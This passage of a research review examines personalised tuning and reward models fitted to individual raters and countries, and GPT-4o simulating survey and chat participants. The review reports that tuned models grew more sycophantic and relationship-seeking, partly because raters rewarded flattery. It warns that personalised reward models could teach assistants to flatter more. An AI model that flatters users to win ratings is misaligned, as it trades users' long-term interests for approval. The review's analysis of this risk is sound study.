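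| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | 1.31 | 1.02 | +4.3 | +2.5 |
| Generic model | 22.0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted profile | 17.7% | 0.80 | 0.98 | −3.6 | −2.0 |

Both tuned models clearly beat the generic one, including on emotional wellbeing. The difference between the two tuned models was much smaller. The personalised model scored about 1.5 points higher than the pooled one on the ratings, but ranked above it only 51% of the time in the final rankings (95% confidence interval 49% to 53%). Participants said they would pay 43 cents a week more for the personalised model than for the generic one, and 33 cents more for the pooled one, though they did not actually pay.

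Answers were less popular when the prompt included a profile of the person than when the model had no information about them, largely because the prompted model wrote the shortest answers. At equal length, its disadvantage in the opening choices nearly disappeared, but it still did no better than the generic model. The type of profile made little difference. Kirk and colleagues caution that they used small open models and did not optimise the prompts, and that prompting probably works better with leading models.

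### Length and sycophancy

Opening replies averaged 355 characters for the tuned models, 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. The tuned models' replies were only eight or nine words longer than the generic model's, but an extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose a reply by 1.57, with its other measured qualities held equal. At that rate, 49 extra characters would multiply the odds of beating the generic reply by about 1.25, which accounts for most of the pooled model's 1.31. Chen and colleagues had already found that PRISM's raters rewarded length, and the models evidently learned this from the ratings.

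Personalised tuning kept a small advantage in opening choices at equal length, and Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that the personal weights capture something besides a taste for longer text. The final rankings support this less well, because after adjusting for length, both tuned models were each 1.19 times as likely as the generic one to come first. But length is harder to interpret over a whole conversation, since people may talk longer with a model they already like.

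Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The tuned models scored higher than the other two models by 0.50 on sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), 0.63 on relationship-seeking (such as claiming shared experiences), and 0.46 on specificity (concrete and tailored content).

Participants rewarded all three traits. With length and the other traits held equal, one more point of specificity raised a conversation's rating by 4.9 points, one of sycophancy by 2.3 and one of relationship-seeking by 1.1. Multiplying these effects by the changes in the models gives a rough breakdown of the tuned models' average lead of 6.9 points over the other two:

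- specificity, 2.2 points
- length, 1.9 points
- sycophancy, 1.1 points
- relationship-seeking, 0.7 points

This treats the correlations as causes, so the figures are approximate. Still, they suggest that sycophancy contributed slightly to the tuned models' success, and that much of the gain came from longer and more specific answers. Kirk and colleagues worry about the sycophancy, because people may reward flattery in a short test and be worse off for it after months of use.

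### Why the personal part added so little

The pooled model already had three quarters of the personalised model's advantage in ratings. The simplest explanation is that participants mostly wanted the same things. Someone in Chile and someone in Latvia may disagree about religion and still both prefer the more specific of two answers. Kirk and colleagues expected that training on people with conflicting wishes might make the model worse for each of them, but found no such effect.

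However, people's preferences may differ substantially even if this method yields only a small gain. Participants typically supplied about six conversations each, and the model represented each person with only ten weights. Zhang and colleagues found that the answers rated in PRISM were also too alike to give participants much chance to show conflicting values.

Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled model may already adapt to people through their questions. If religious participants tend to ask about faith and prefer a certain kind of reply, the model can learn to give that reply to questions about faith without information about who is asking. Consistent with this, participants picked the pooled model's opening reply as the most personalised 1.51 times as often as the generic model's, compared with 1.62 times for the personalised model, which was trained to recognise them. The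 difference between the two tuned models was not statistically significant.

Changes in taste are a less likely explanation. When participants read what they had written two years earlier about how an AI model should behave, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences.

The small gain may also not have come from personalisation. Besides using the user's identity, the personalised model had ten extra vectors and a two-part loss, which the pooled model lacked. Giving some participants a model with another user's weights would have separated these effects, but none of the four models provided this control.

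### GPT-4o in the participants' place

The second half of PRISM-X used GPT-4o to simulate each participant. The prompt contained the person's demographics, their description of their own values, and their statement of how an AI model should behave, but not their past ratings.

In one version, GPT-4o read the real person's four conversations and ranked the models as if it were that person. In the other, it received only the instructions for the round, held its own conversations with the four models, and ranked them. Kirk and colleagues compared the results with the human rankings in 1,855 trials.

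| Basis for the ranking | Correct favourite | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, its own conversations | 32.3% | About 56% |
| GPT-4o, the real conversations | 40.1% | About 61% |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | About 79% |

The last row is the self-consistency baseline, which measures how well a person's ratings match their own ranking. GPT-4o got about a third of the way from chance to this baseline when given the real conversations, and about a sixth of the way when given conversations it generated. Letting it continue from the person's real opening message did not help.

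The baseline measures agreement between two questions asked minutes apart, so it doesn't measure how stable a preference is over weeks. It also depends on which measures are compared. The favourite by rating and the favourite by willingness to pay matched 72.3% of the time, but people's behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first after the opening replies, matched their stated favourite only 30–39% of the time.

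Always picking the personalised model as the winner would have been right almost as often as GPT-4o was in its own conversations, without using any information about the participants. The human rankings imply that the personalised model had a 31% chance of coming first in any trial. In the datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer was a similarly strong baseline.

### How the simulated users went wrong

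GPT-4o's rankings depended heavily on the order in which it saw the models. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, so each position should have won a quarter of the time. People came close to this, slightly favouring the last position at 28.6%. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model best in 44.9% of trials and the last in only 7.2%. When it read the real conversations, it ranked the first best in 33.8% and the last in 15.0%.

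The simulated users also chose different topics, preferring standard policy debates such as universal basic income, remote work and work–life balance. Only the real participants brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, immigration to the UK, or news from after GPT-4o's training. Simulated users resembled each other far more than real ones did, most of all when discussing their emotional wellbeing, the subject on which real conversations varied most.

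Simulated users also wrote differently from real ones. GPT-5.4 scored users' messages for sycophancy towards the assistant, and simulated users averaged 3.4, compared with 1.2 for real users. The lowest possible score went to 90% of the real conversations. Simulated users revealed more about themselves and often repeated phrases from their profiles. Their writing averaged 2.3 for naturalness, compared with 7.3 for real users.

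These differences changed the behaviour of the models under test, which were more sycophantic, specific and opinionated with simulated users. The tuned models also tended to flatter more when a real user became more flattering, but slightly less when a simulated user did. A test with simulated users could therefore miss mutual flattery that would escalate with real users.

GPT-4o favored length, specificity and sycophancy about as much as the participants did, which helps explain why its overall results look so much better than its individual predictions.

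### Getting the order right

Kirk and colleagues used each set of rankings to estimate every model's chance of coming first. The estimates from GPT-4o's rankings correlated with the human ones at 0.99 when it read the real conversations and at 0.98 when it had conversations of its own. Each of these near-perfect correlations is based on only four models: two tuned models that people liked and two others that they liked less.

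The average length of the opening replies also correlates with the human estimates at 0.99, so a judge that only counted characters would have matched the overall result as well as GPT-4o did. The version with the higher correlation also wrongly ranked the model with personalised tuning slightly below the one with pooled tuning.

Random order also makes the totals more accurate, because a judge that favours whichever model comes first gives every model the same advantage over many trials, and the error largely cancels out. The error remains in a prediction of what one participant will choose in one trial.

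The early case for simulated raters also rested mainly on aggregate results, though with more models. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced crowdworkers with 13 simulated annotators, built from several language models and differently worded prompts, at about a fiftieth of the cost. They trained and tested models with simulated feedback, then repeated much of the work with human feedback. The two rankings of eleven systems correlated at 0.98, or at 0.94 when only the systems they had trained were included.

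The simulated annotators agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). The simulation could therefore stand in for a typical member of the pool, but none of the 13 simulated annotators represented a particular person. The pool was also unusually uniform, because Dubois and colleagues had kept only the 16 of 34 candidates who agreed with the researchers' own judgments more than 70% of the time.

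AlpacaFarm also showed that a simulation of raters has to do more than agree with them. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as well as the full pool of simulated annotators did, but its judgments were much more consistent than people's. When training on human feedback optimized the reward model's score too far, people began to like the resulting answers less. This decline did not appear with GPT-4's feedback, but it did once Dubois and colleagues used varied simulated annotators and reversed a quarter of the judgments at random.

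The more realistic simulated feedback was worse for training a model that people would like. The starting model won 44% of human comparisons against OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Its win rate was 43% after training on the noisy simulated feedback, 50% after training on GPT-4's consistent feedback, and 55% after training on human feedback. A developer who wants a better assistant may therefore choose a different simulator from a researcher who wants to know how raters behave.

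### Learning from a rater's own examples

Kirk and colleagues say their simulation tests a common but fairly naive method, not the best that simulators can do. The simulation used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and gave it only a simple profile of each person. One obvious improvement is to show the model how that person has judged other answers.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 32 professional annotators, who made 4,200 judgments of answer pairs from HH-RLHF. They chose the more helpful answer in half the judgments and the more harmless one in the other half, and could always choose "neutral" instead. Afterward, they watched a replay of their session and explained their reasons aloud. The researchers also recorded mouse movements, clicks and scrolling.

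He and colleagues tested four language models from 2024 and 2025 on 60 further judgments per rater. For each prediction, the model was given one to eight of the rater's earlier judgments, with or without the reasons and the recordings. It first predicted whether the rater would have a preference, and then which answer they would prefer.

The largest gain came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and the rater's reasons for each. Its accuracy on harmlessness rose 9.9 percentage points, from 48.2% without examples to 58.1%, and its accuracy on helpfulness rose from 50.0% to 55.8%. This is the setup that He and colleagues recommend after trying 64 combinations. Across all combinations, the average gain was 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness.

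Reasons were the most useful addition. Averaged over models and numbers of examples, they raised accuracy from 48.9% with judgments alone to 50.5% on harmlessness, and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness. Adding the recordings instead of reasons lowered accuracy on both. Reasons take time to collect, though, since annotators needed about five minutes to explain a judgment they had made in less than one.

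He and colleagues included the kind of control that PRISM-X lacked, comparing predictions made from a rater's own examples with predictions made from other raters' examples. Using the rater's own examples raised accuracy from 45.0% to 47.7% on harmlessness and from 47.1% to 51.5% on helpfulness. On harmlessness, there was no advantage with one example, but an advantage appeared as the number of examples grew. The models had therefore learned a little about the individual raters.

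The average simulation did about as well as always guessing the label that a rater used most often. Guessing this way was slightly more accurate on harmlessness and less accurate on helpfulness, but neither difference was statistically significant. The majority label from the three people who judged the same pair, including the rater, matched the rater's own label nearly 80% of the time. A developer who already has other people's judgments of the same answers would do far better to use those than to simulate the rater.

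He and colleagues point out that when a rater disagreed with the majority, their simulations predicted the rater's label correctly 36–37% of the time, whereas the majority label is always wrong in these cases. But with only three labels, a random guess would be right 33% of the time. The comparison with other raters' examples is stronger evidence that the simulations picked up personal preferences.

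### Which raters are hard to predict

Average accuracy on harmlessness ranged from 38% for the rater who was hardest to predict to 57% for the easiest, and on helpfulness it ranged from 39% to 66%. Raters who often disagreed with others about the same pairs were harder to predict on both tasks. Raters who often chose "neutral" were also harder to predict, especially on helpfulness, where the correlation between neutral choices and accuracy was −0.89, compared with −0.27 on harmlessness.

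Part of the difficulty comes from the simulators. On harmlessness, people chose "neutral" 44% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it less than 2% of the time without examples and only about 16% with them. The researchers had balanced the examples between "neutral" and a preference wherever they could, so the prompt did not show how often a given rater had no preference. The simple method of guessing a rater's most common label uses this information.

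Ten people judged both helpfulness and harmlessness. Those who often chose "neutral" on one task tended to do so on the other (correlation 0.73), but how predictable they were on one task was only weakly correlated with how predictable they were on the other (0.18). He and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge the same pair twice, so it is unclear how many of the hard-to-predict raters had firm but unusual preferences and how many would have changed their answers.

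## Training models to represent particular groups and raters

Developers usually post-train a model to be a good assistant. In many tests, the post-trained model predicts people less accurately than its base model does. This could be due to the extra training itself or to the aim of making a good assistant. Training a model further to reproduce what people did helps show which is responsible.

Centaur, a model of this kind, was trained on participants' responses in Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. Binz and colleagues found that this training improved its predictions of people's responses in experiments outside its training data by an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10), twice the average loss they found in reasoning models. If the errors were normally distributed, a random error made without this training would be larger than a random error of Centaur's about 58% of the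 time.

Further training therefore doesn't have to make a model worse at predicting people. But the new tasks were still psychology experiments, so Centaur's success on them is little evidence that it can predict people's opinions or their preferences between AI answers.

### Two survey studies that seem to disagree

Two studies from September 2026 trained models on survey answers and reported nearly opposite results. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) found that the models' answers were about as varied as people's after training on roughly 3,000 examples. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, the most accurate model's answers had only half the spread of people's after survey training. The figure was 70–87% in five Western countries and 11% in Nigeria.

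The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Skobelev and colleagues | *The Limits of Simulated Societies* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four assistants with 2 to 4 billion parameters | Tülu 3 70B and Qwen 3.5 9B |
| Surveys | Two American surveys and the World Values Survey | World Values Survey in 12 countries |
| Training of the headline model | Supervised, on people's answers | DPO, on pairs of answers |
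| Test questions | Same as in training | Six new questions |
| What counts as the model's answer | Its probabilities for all the options | One answer per simulated person |
| Measure of variety | Chance that two answers match | Standard deviation of the answers |

Skobelev and colleagues gave each model a short profile, with details such as decade, age, sex, race, region and education, and a question with lettered options. For every real respondent, the loss was the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that person's answer. As in reward model training, this loss is lowest when the predicted shares match the real ones, so if residents split 60/40 on closing the main street, the model learns to predict 60/40.

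To measure variety, the researchers calculated the chance that two independent answers match, which is the sum of the squared shares of each answer. For the 60/40 split, it is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. For a model that says "yes" 90% of the time, it is 0.82. The collision ratio is the model's figure divided by the human one, here 1.58. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as the human answers, and a higher ratio means they vary too little.

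Before training, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, depending on the survey. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, already had a ratio close to 1. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey. On the General Social Survey, 3,000 examples are only about eight answers per question, so the models can't have learned each group's split separately. They seem to have learned something more general, perhaps just how certain to be about this kind of question.

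Smaller amounts of data sometimes did harm. On the General Social Survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before it came back down. Skobelev and colleagues show that random error in the fitted probabilities tends to raise the ratio. For example, if one training run gives 80/20 and another gives 40/60, their average is the correct 60/40. But their chances of a match are 0.68 and 0.52, which average 0.60, while the correct split gives 0.52. Consistent errors can push the ratio in either direction.

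They also prove that the gap between the model's chance of a match and the population's is never larger than the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. The model's variety therefore has to approach the population's as its loss approaches that minimum. A model that predicts 70/30 for the town has a divergence of 0.023, so its gap can be at most 0.15, and the actual gap is 0.06.

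A model can produce the right amount of variety and still predict the wrong answers. For example, a model that predicts 40/60 for the town has a collision ratio of exactly 1 but gets the majority wrong. Skobelev and colleagues therefore also measured TVD. The median TVD was between 0.32 and 0.76 before training, and fell to between 0.06 and 0.11 after training on all the available data (1.5 to 4.7 million answers per survey). The error kept falling as the data grew, so the predicted shares needed far more than 3,000 examples to become this accurate.

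Those human figures included people from the training data. The median TVD after training was 0.19 to 0.28 when measured only against respondents the researchers had not used for training or for monitoring it. Part of this error is sampling noise, because some groups contained only about five such respondents.

A larger limitation is that the models were trained on other people's answers to every test question. A town council that already has thousands of answers about the main street has little need to simulate residents' views, though it might use a simulation to estimate the views of groups with few respondents.

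### Why the second study found so little spread

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* set a harder task. Each simulated person had a description of about 60 words, covering religion, trust in others and traditional values as well as age and country. The models learned from 15 questions and were tested on six others. For each person, the models gave only the most probable answer. The study then divided the standard deviation of these answers by that of the real answers in the same country.

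This measure penalizes even a model with perfect knowledge. If 60% of the people who share a description say yes, the most probable answer for each of them is "yes", and predicting it removes the spread among them. The study estimates that a predictor giving each person the average answer of everyone with the same description would keep only about 31% of the human spread, compared with 50% for the tuned Tülu model.

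In Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, however, the model kept 11%, 16% and 25%, while the averaging predictor would keep an estimated 31%, 38% and 33%. The study concludes that the model discards differences that the descriptions support. This is plausible but not certain, because the model gives the most probable answer rather than the average. If 60% of one group and 90% of another choose "1" on a ten-point scale, their averages probably differ, but "1" is the most probable answer for both. The model predicted 61% of Nigerian answers correctly, but only 53% of American ones.

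Those guesses can be good predictions and still stereotype a group. One question was whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10. The tuned model answered 1 for all 1,544 people in 11 countries, but the Kenyan respondents' answers averaged 3.44, with a standard deviation of 2.95. A researcher who relied on the model would wrongly conclude that everyone in Kenya thinks it is never justifiable.

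The study also sampled answers from the tuned Tülu model's full probabilities instead of taking only the most probable answer. Only 3.7% of the answers changed, and the share of the spread the model kept rose from 0.50 to 0.51, so taking the most probable answer does not fully explain the lost spread. The tuned model put nearly all its probability on single answers, while the models that Skobelev and colleagues trained had learned to spread theirs more widely.

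The difference in training method accounts for much of this. In each DPO pair, the preferred answer was the respondent's own, and the rejected answer was a different one someone else had given to the same question. In the town, "yes" would be the preferred answer in 60 of every 100 pairs and "no" in the other 40. The study set β to 0.05, so by the formula for reward training, perfect DPO would multiply the starting odds of "yes" by 1.5 to the twentieth power, or about 3,300. From even odds, the model would end up saying "yes" more than 99.9% of the time. Real training moves the model in the same direction but stops well short of this.

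The study's results for Qwen 3.5 9B, which it trained in four ways, also suggest that the method matters:

| Survey training | Correct answers | Share of the human spread kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 0.73 |
| Supervised, on people's answers | 52.9% | 0.68 |
| DPO | 53.0% | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for accuracy | 38.6% | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for common answers | 47.5% | 0.21 |

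Supervised training, the method Skobelev and colleagues used, improved accuracy as much as DPO did and reduced spread less than half as much. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time, so neither method taught this model much about individuals.

The last reward in the table was meant to teach the model the distribution of answers. It was higher for answers that were more common in the person's country. In the town, "yes" would get 1 point and "no" would get 0.67, so a model that always says "yes" gets the most points. The reward can therefore teach a model to ignore the minority, even though it is calculated from the whole distribution.

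Supervised training doesn't preserve variety by itself either. Instruction tuning, which is also supervised, removed half of Tülu's spread, which fell from 1.21 to 0.81 for Western countries and from 1.22 to 0.43 for non-Western ones. Survey tuning differs in its examples, which teach the model a population's answers rather than an assistant's replies. Some of the base model's spread was error, though, since its answers varied more than people's do and were about as accurate as the instruction-tuned model's.

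The two studies are therefore compatible. Training on people's real answers can give a model the right amount of variety on questions it has seen, while training it to choose the better of two answers tends to reduce that variety. Neither study measured the full probabilities a supervised model assigns to answers on new questions, which would be the most useful test. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* cites earlier work in which training on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments made predictions for unseen studies 26% closer to the human distributions. But Ahn and colleagues found that a model trained on the same collection explained under 2% of how individuals differed from the average.

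Asking for percentages, which doesn't require retraining the model, helped here too. When GPT-4o stated a distribution and a program sampled each person's answer from it, the spread of answers to the question about domestic violence rose from zero to almost exactly the human amount. The average distance from the human distributions fell from 0.63 to 0.57, but accuracy for individuals also fell, from 51% to 40%. The method also exaggerated disagreement on questions where nearly everyone agrees, such as the importance of family.

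### Correcting for how each rater uses the scale

Training on survey data can teach a model how a group answers, but representing individual raters requires some record of which rater made each judgment. Distributional preference learning doesn't use such a record, so it can only show that raters disagree. Personalised DPO builds each rater's identity into the assistant, while other researchers distinguish between raters in the reward model.

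Models of particular groups or raters have to improve on a reward model that ignores who the rater is. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) trained such a reward model, with 7 billion parameters, on the pooled choices of 1,113 PRISM participants and tested it on 278 others. It picked the preferred answer in 64.00% of their pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The self-consistency baseline of about 79% in PRISM-X gives a rough idea of the room for improvement, although it comes from judgments of whole conversations.

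Raj then fitted a correction for each rater:

predicted rating = slope × reward model's score + offset

The offset captures how generous a rater is, and the slope captures how strongly their ratings respond to the model's score. Someone with few ratings may look generous by chance, so the method moves each estimate towards the average rater's. The share of a rater's apparent difference that it keeps is

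τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance of the true differences between raters and V is the variance due to chance, which shrinks as ratings accumulate. With Raj's PRISM figures for the offset, τ² is about 116 and V is about 552 divided by the number of ratings. A rater who seems ten points too generous after six ratings gets a correction of 5.6 points. After fifty ratings, the correction would be 9.1 points.

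This reduced the typical error in predicting a participant's ratings by 8.58%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points on the hundred-point scale. Most of the gain came from the offset, which alone reduced the error by 7.46%. The offset works even when the reward model's scores are meaningless, because it only adjusts for some people giving higher ratings than others.

The correction did not improve predictions of which answer a rater prefers, because adding a constant to two scores, or multiplying both by a positive number, never changes which is higher. If the reward model scores "yes" above "no" on closing the main street, every shopkeeper's corrected scores will also put "yes" above "no". The method learns how a rater uses the scale, but not which answers they prefer.

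The size of the scores still matters when they are used for training. In a reinforcement learning test, Raj found that training on uncorrected scores failed once the assistant had moved far from its reference model, while training on corrected scores continued to work.

The method needs at least five ratings per person. With about three, it did worse than no correction. Even with all the available ratings, it made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. Moving people towards the average does the most harm to those with few ratings or unusual habits, and Raj recommends checking how this affects minorities.

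Demographic details could not replace the ratings. Of six characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender had a statistically reliable link to the corrections, and it explained just 1.8% of their variation.

### Learning what each rater looks for

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, tried to learn individual users' tastes directly. Their reward model is a language model that writes out its reasoning. Given three of a user's past choices, it describes what this person seems to want in the current situation and turns the description into a list of weighted criteria. It then uses these criteria to score the two answers being compared. The criteria depend on the question, so for the same user they can include specific song titles when the question is about music and a balance of views when it is about moral responsibility.

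The model first learned to imitate analyses by OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for scoring the chosen answer higher and for covering users' stated preferences. A final stage focused on difficult pairs.

With more computing time, the model can analyse the same user 16 times and average the scores. It can also add scores based on the past choices of eight similar users. The table shows the accuracy of 8-billion-parameter models on pairs from PRISM and Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). An earlier project selected these users' data because they seemed suitable for personalisation, so the gains may be smaller for ordinary users.

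| Reward model | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, no user information | 63.3% | 67.2% |
| Three earlier personalised models | 56.7–58.3% | 57.3–58.1% |
| P-GenRM | 65.3% | 72.7% |
| P-GenRM, 16 analyses plus eight similar users | 68.1% | 75.9% |
| P-GenRM, eight similar users only | 57.7% | 66.9% |

Personalising reward models doesn't always help, since three earlier methods did worse than pooling everybody's preferences. On PRISM, P-GenRM beats the pooled model by two points, or by nearly five with the extra computation. Some of that lead may come from reasoning in words, which the pooled model doesn't do.

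The last row is better evidence that the model uses personal information. When the model was given only the choices of similar users, its accuracy on PRISM fell below that of the pooled model. Those choices helped only when combined with the user's own.

Three past choices per person is a modest requirement, but accuracy is lower with fewer. On Chatbot Arena, it was 60% with one choice, 65% with two and 73% with three, and a fourth choice did not improve it.

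This approach also creates privacy risks. The developer has to keep people's choices linked to them, and the model turns those choices into a written profile. A profile that predicts which answer someone prefers on abortion or religion may reveal what they believe. The developer also uses people's recorded choices to score answers for other, similar users. Dropping the identifiers would avoid these risks but rule out personalisation.

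Zhang, Lin and colleagues used P-GenRM to train an assistant with 8 billion parameters. Three AI judges rated how well its answers suited each user; no users judged the answers. The assistant scored 3.35 out of 5, compared with 2.95 before this training and 3.21 for an untuned model with 72 billion parameters. A high score means that an answer resembles what the person has chosen before, which is not always good for them.

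Participants in PRISM-X rewarded sycophancy, so a reward model that represents each rater faithfully could teach an assistant to flatter people more the more they enjoy it. This problem is easier to notice in written criteria than in the numerical weights that personalised DPO assigns to each person, because a developer can read the criteria and remove any that reward agreement.

### Reward models for countries

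A group can provide more data than one person, so a reward model for each country is a natural compromise. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) trained such models on PRISM data from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. It left out the United States and the United Kingdom because it regards their preferences as the majority view.

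Most pairs reflect tastes that people everywhere share. To find the others, the researchers scored each pair with a general reward model, which they call the global model, and kept mainly the pairs on which the country's rater disagreed with it. They then gave less weight to extreme disagreements, which could be mistakes or very unusual views. In the simplest version, the weight is the odds that the global model assigns to the rater's choice, so a choice with a 40% chance gets a weight of 0.67 and one with a 10% chance gets 0.11.

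The results below are averages over the seven countries for a small reward model from OpenAssistant. The second column covers only the pairs on which the country's raters had disagreed with the global model.

| Training | Correct on all pairs | Correct where raters disagreed with the global model |
|---|---|---|
| None (the global model) | 58.6% | 0% by definition |
| All of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
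| Only the disagreements | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Disagreements with weights, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The model trained only on cases where Chileans disagreed with others learned to reverse the general preference, so it predicted Chileans' preferences as a whole worse than chance. This is a form of stereotyping, since it treats the ways Chileans differ from others as if they were everything Chileans want.

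The weights fixed this, and the final method did slightly better than ordinary training on all of a country's pairs while using only a third to a half of them. It was ahead in five of the seven countries, but its advantage on the distinctive pairs was only about one percentage point, and it still got more than 70% of them wrong. Oh and colleagues don't regard a high score on those pairs as a goal in itself, because it may indicate a biased model. Even so, most of what these models learned about a country's taste seems to be shared with other countries.

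### From conversations to a country's opinions

If a reward model has learned something about a country's values, it might also predict how people there answer surveys. Oh and colleagues tested this with GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the distribution of answers in each country. Like Elle, they had the reward model score every answer option to a question, then checked whether the most common answers got the highest scores.

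The reported gains over ordinary training are up to seven points across PRISM and GlobalOpinionQA. Because that figure is the best result from several countries and two datasets, it is weak evidence that preferences carry over from conversations to surveys in general. The test also compares only the order of the options, so a reward model that ranks "yes" above "no" passes whether 60% or 90% of a country's respondents chose "yes".

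In a small experiment, Stanford researchers tested whether training passes raters' opinions to a model when nobody intends it to. They took about 600 PRISM pairs each from raters in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, using only conversations in which participants had not been asked to discuss values or controversial subjects. They used DPO to train a separate copy of a half-billion-parameter model on each country's pairs, then compared each copy's answers with survey results from all four countries.

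They found no reliable sign that a model had picked up the opinions of its own raters' country. All four models, including the Chilean and Mexican ones, came closest to American and British opinion, with similarity scores of about 0.74, compared with 0.70–0.72 for Chile and Mexico. The same pattern would appear in all four if the training had changed nothing. The British model even came slightly closer to Chilean opinion than the Chilean model did.

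Differences in style were also slight. The American model's texts had a few more colons, and the British model's had a few more questions. A classifier told their texts apart with 53% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

A model this small, trained on so few examples, might not show an effect that a larger one would. But one would expect this result if choices between neutral answers contain little information about opinions. For example, a shopkeeper and a student who disagree about the main street may both prefer the clearer of two recipes.
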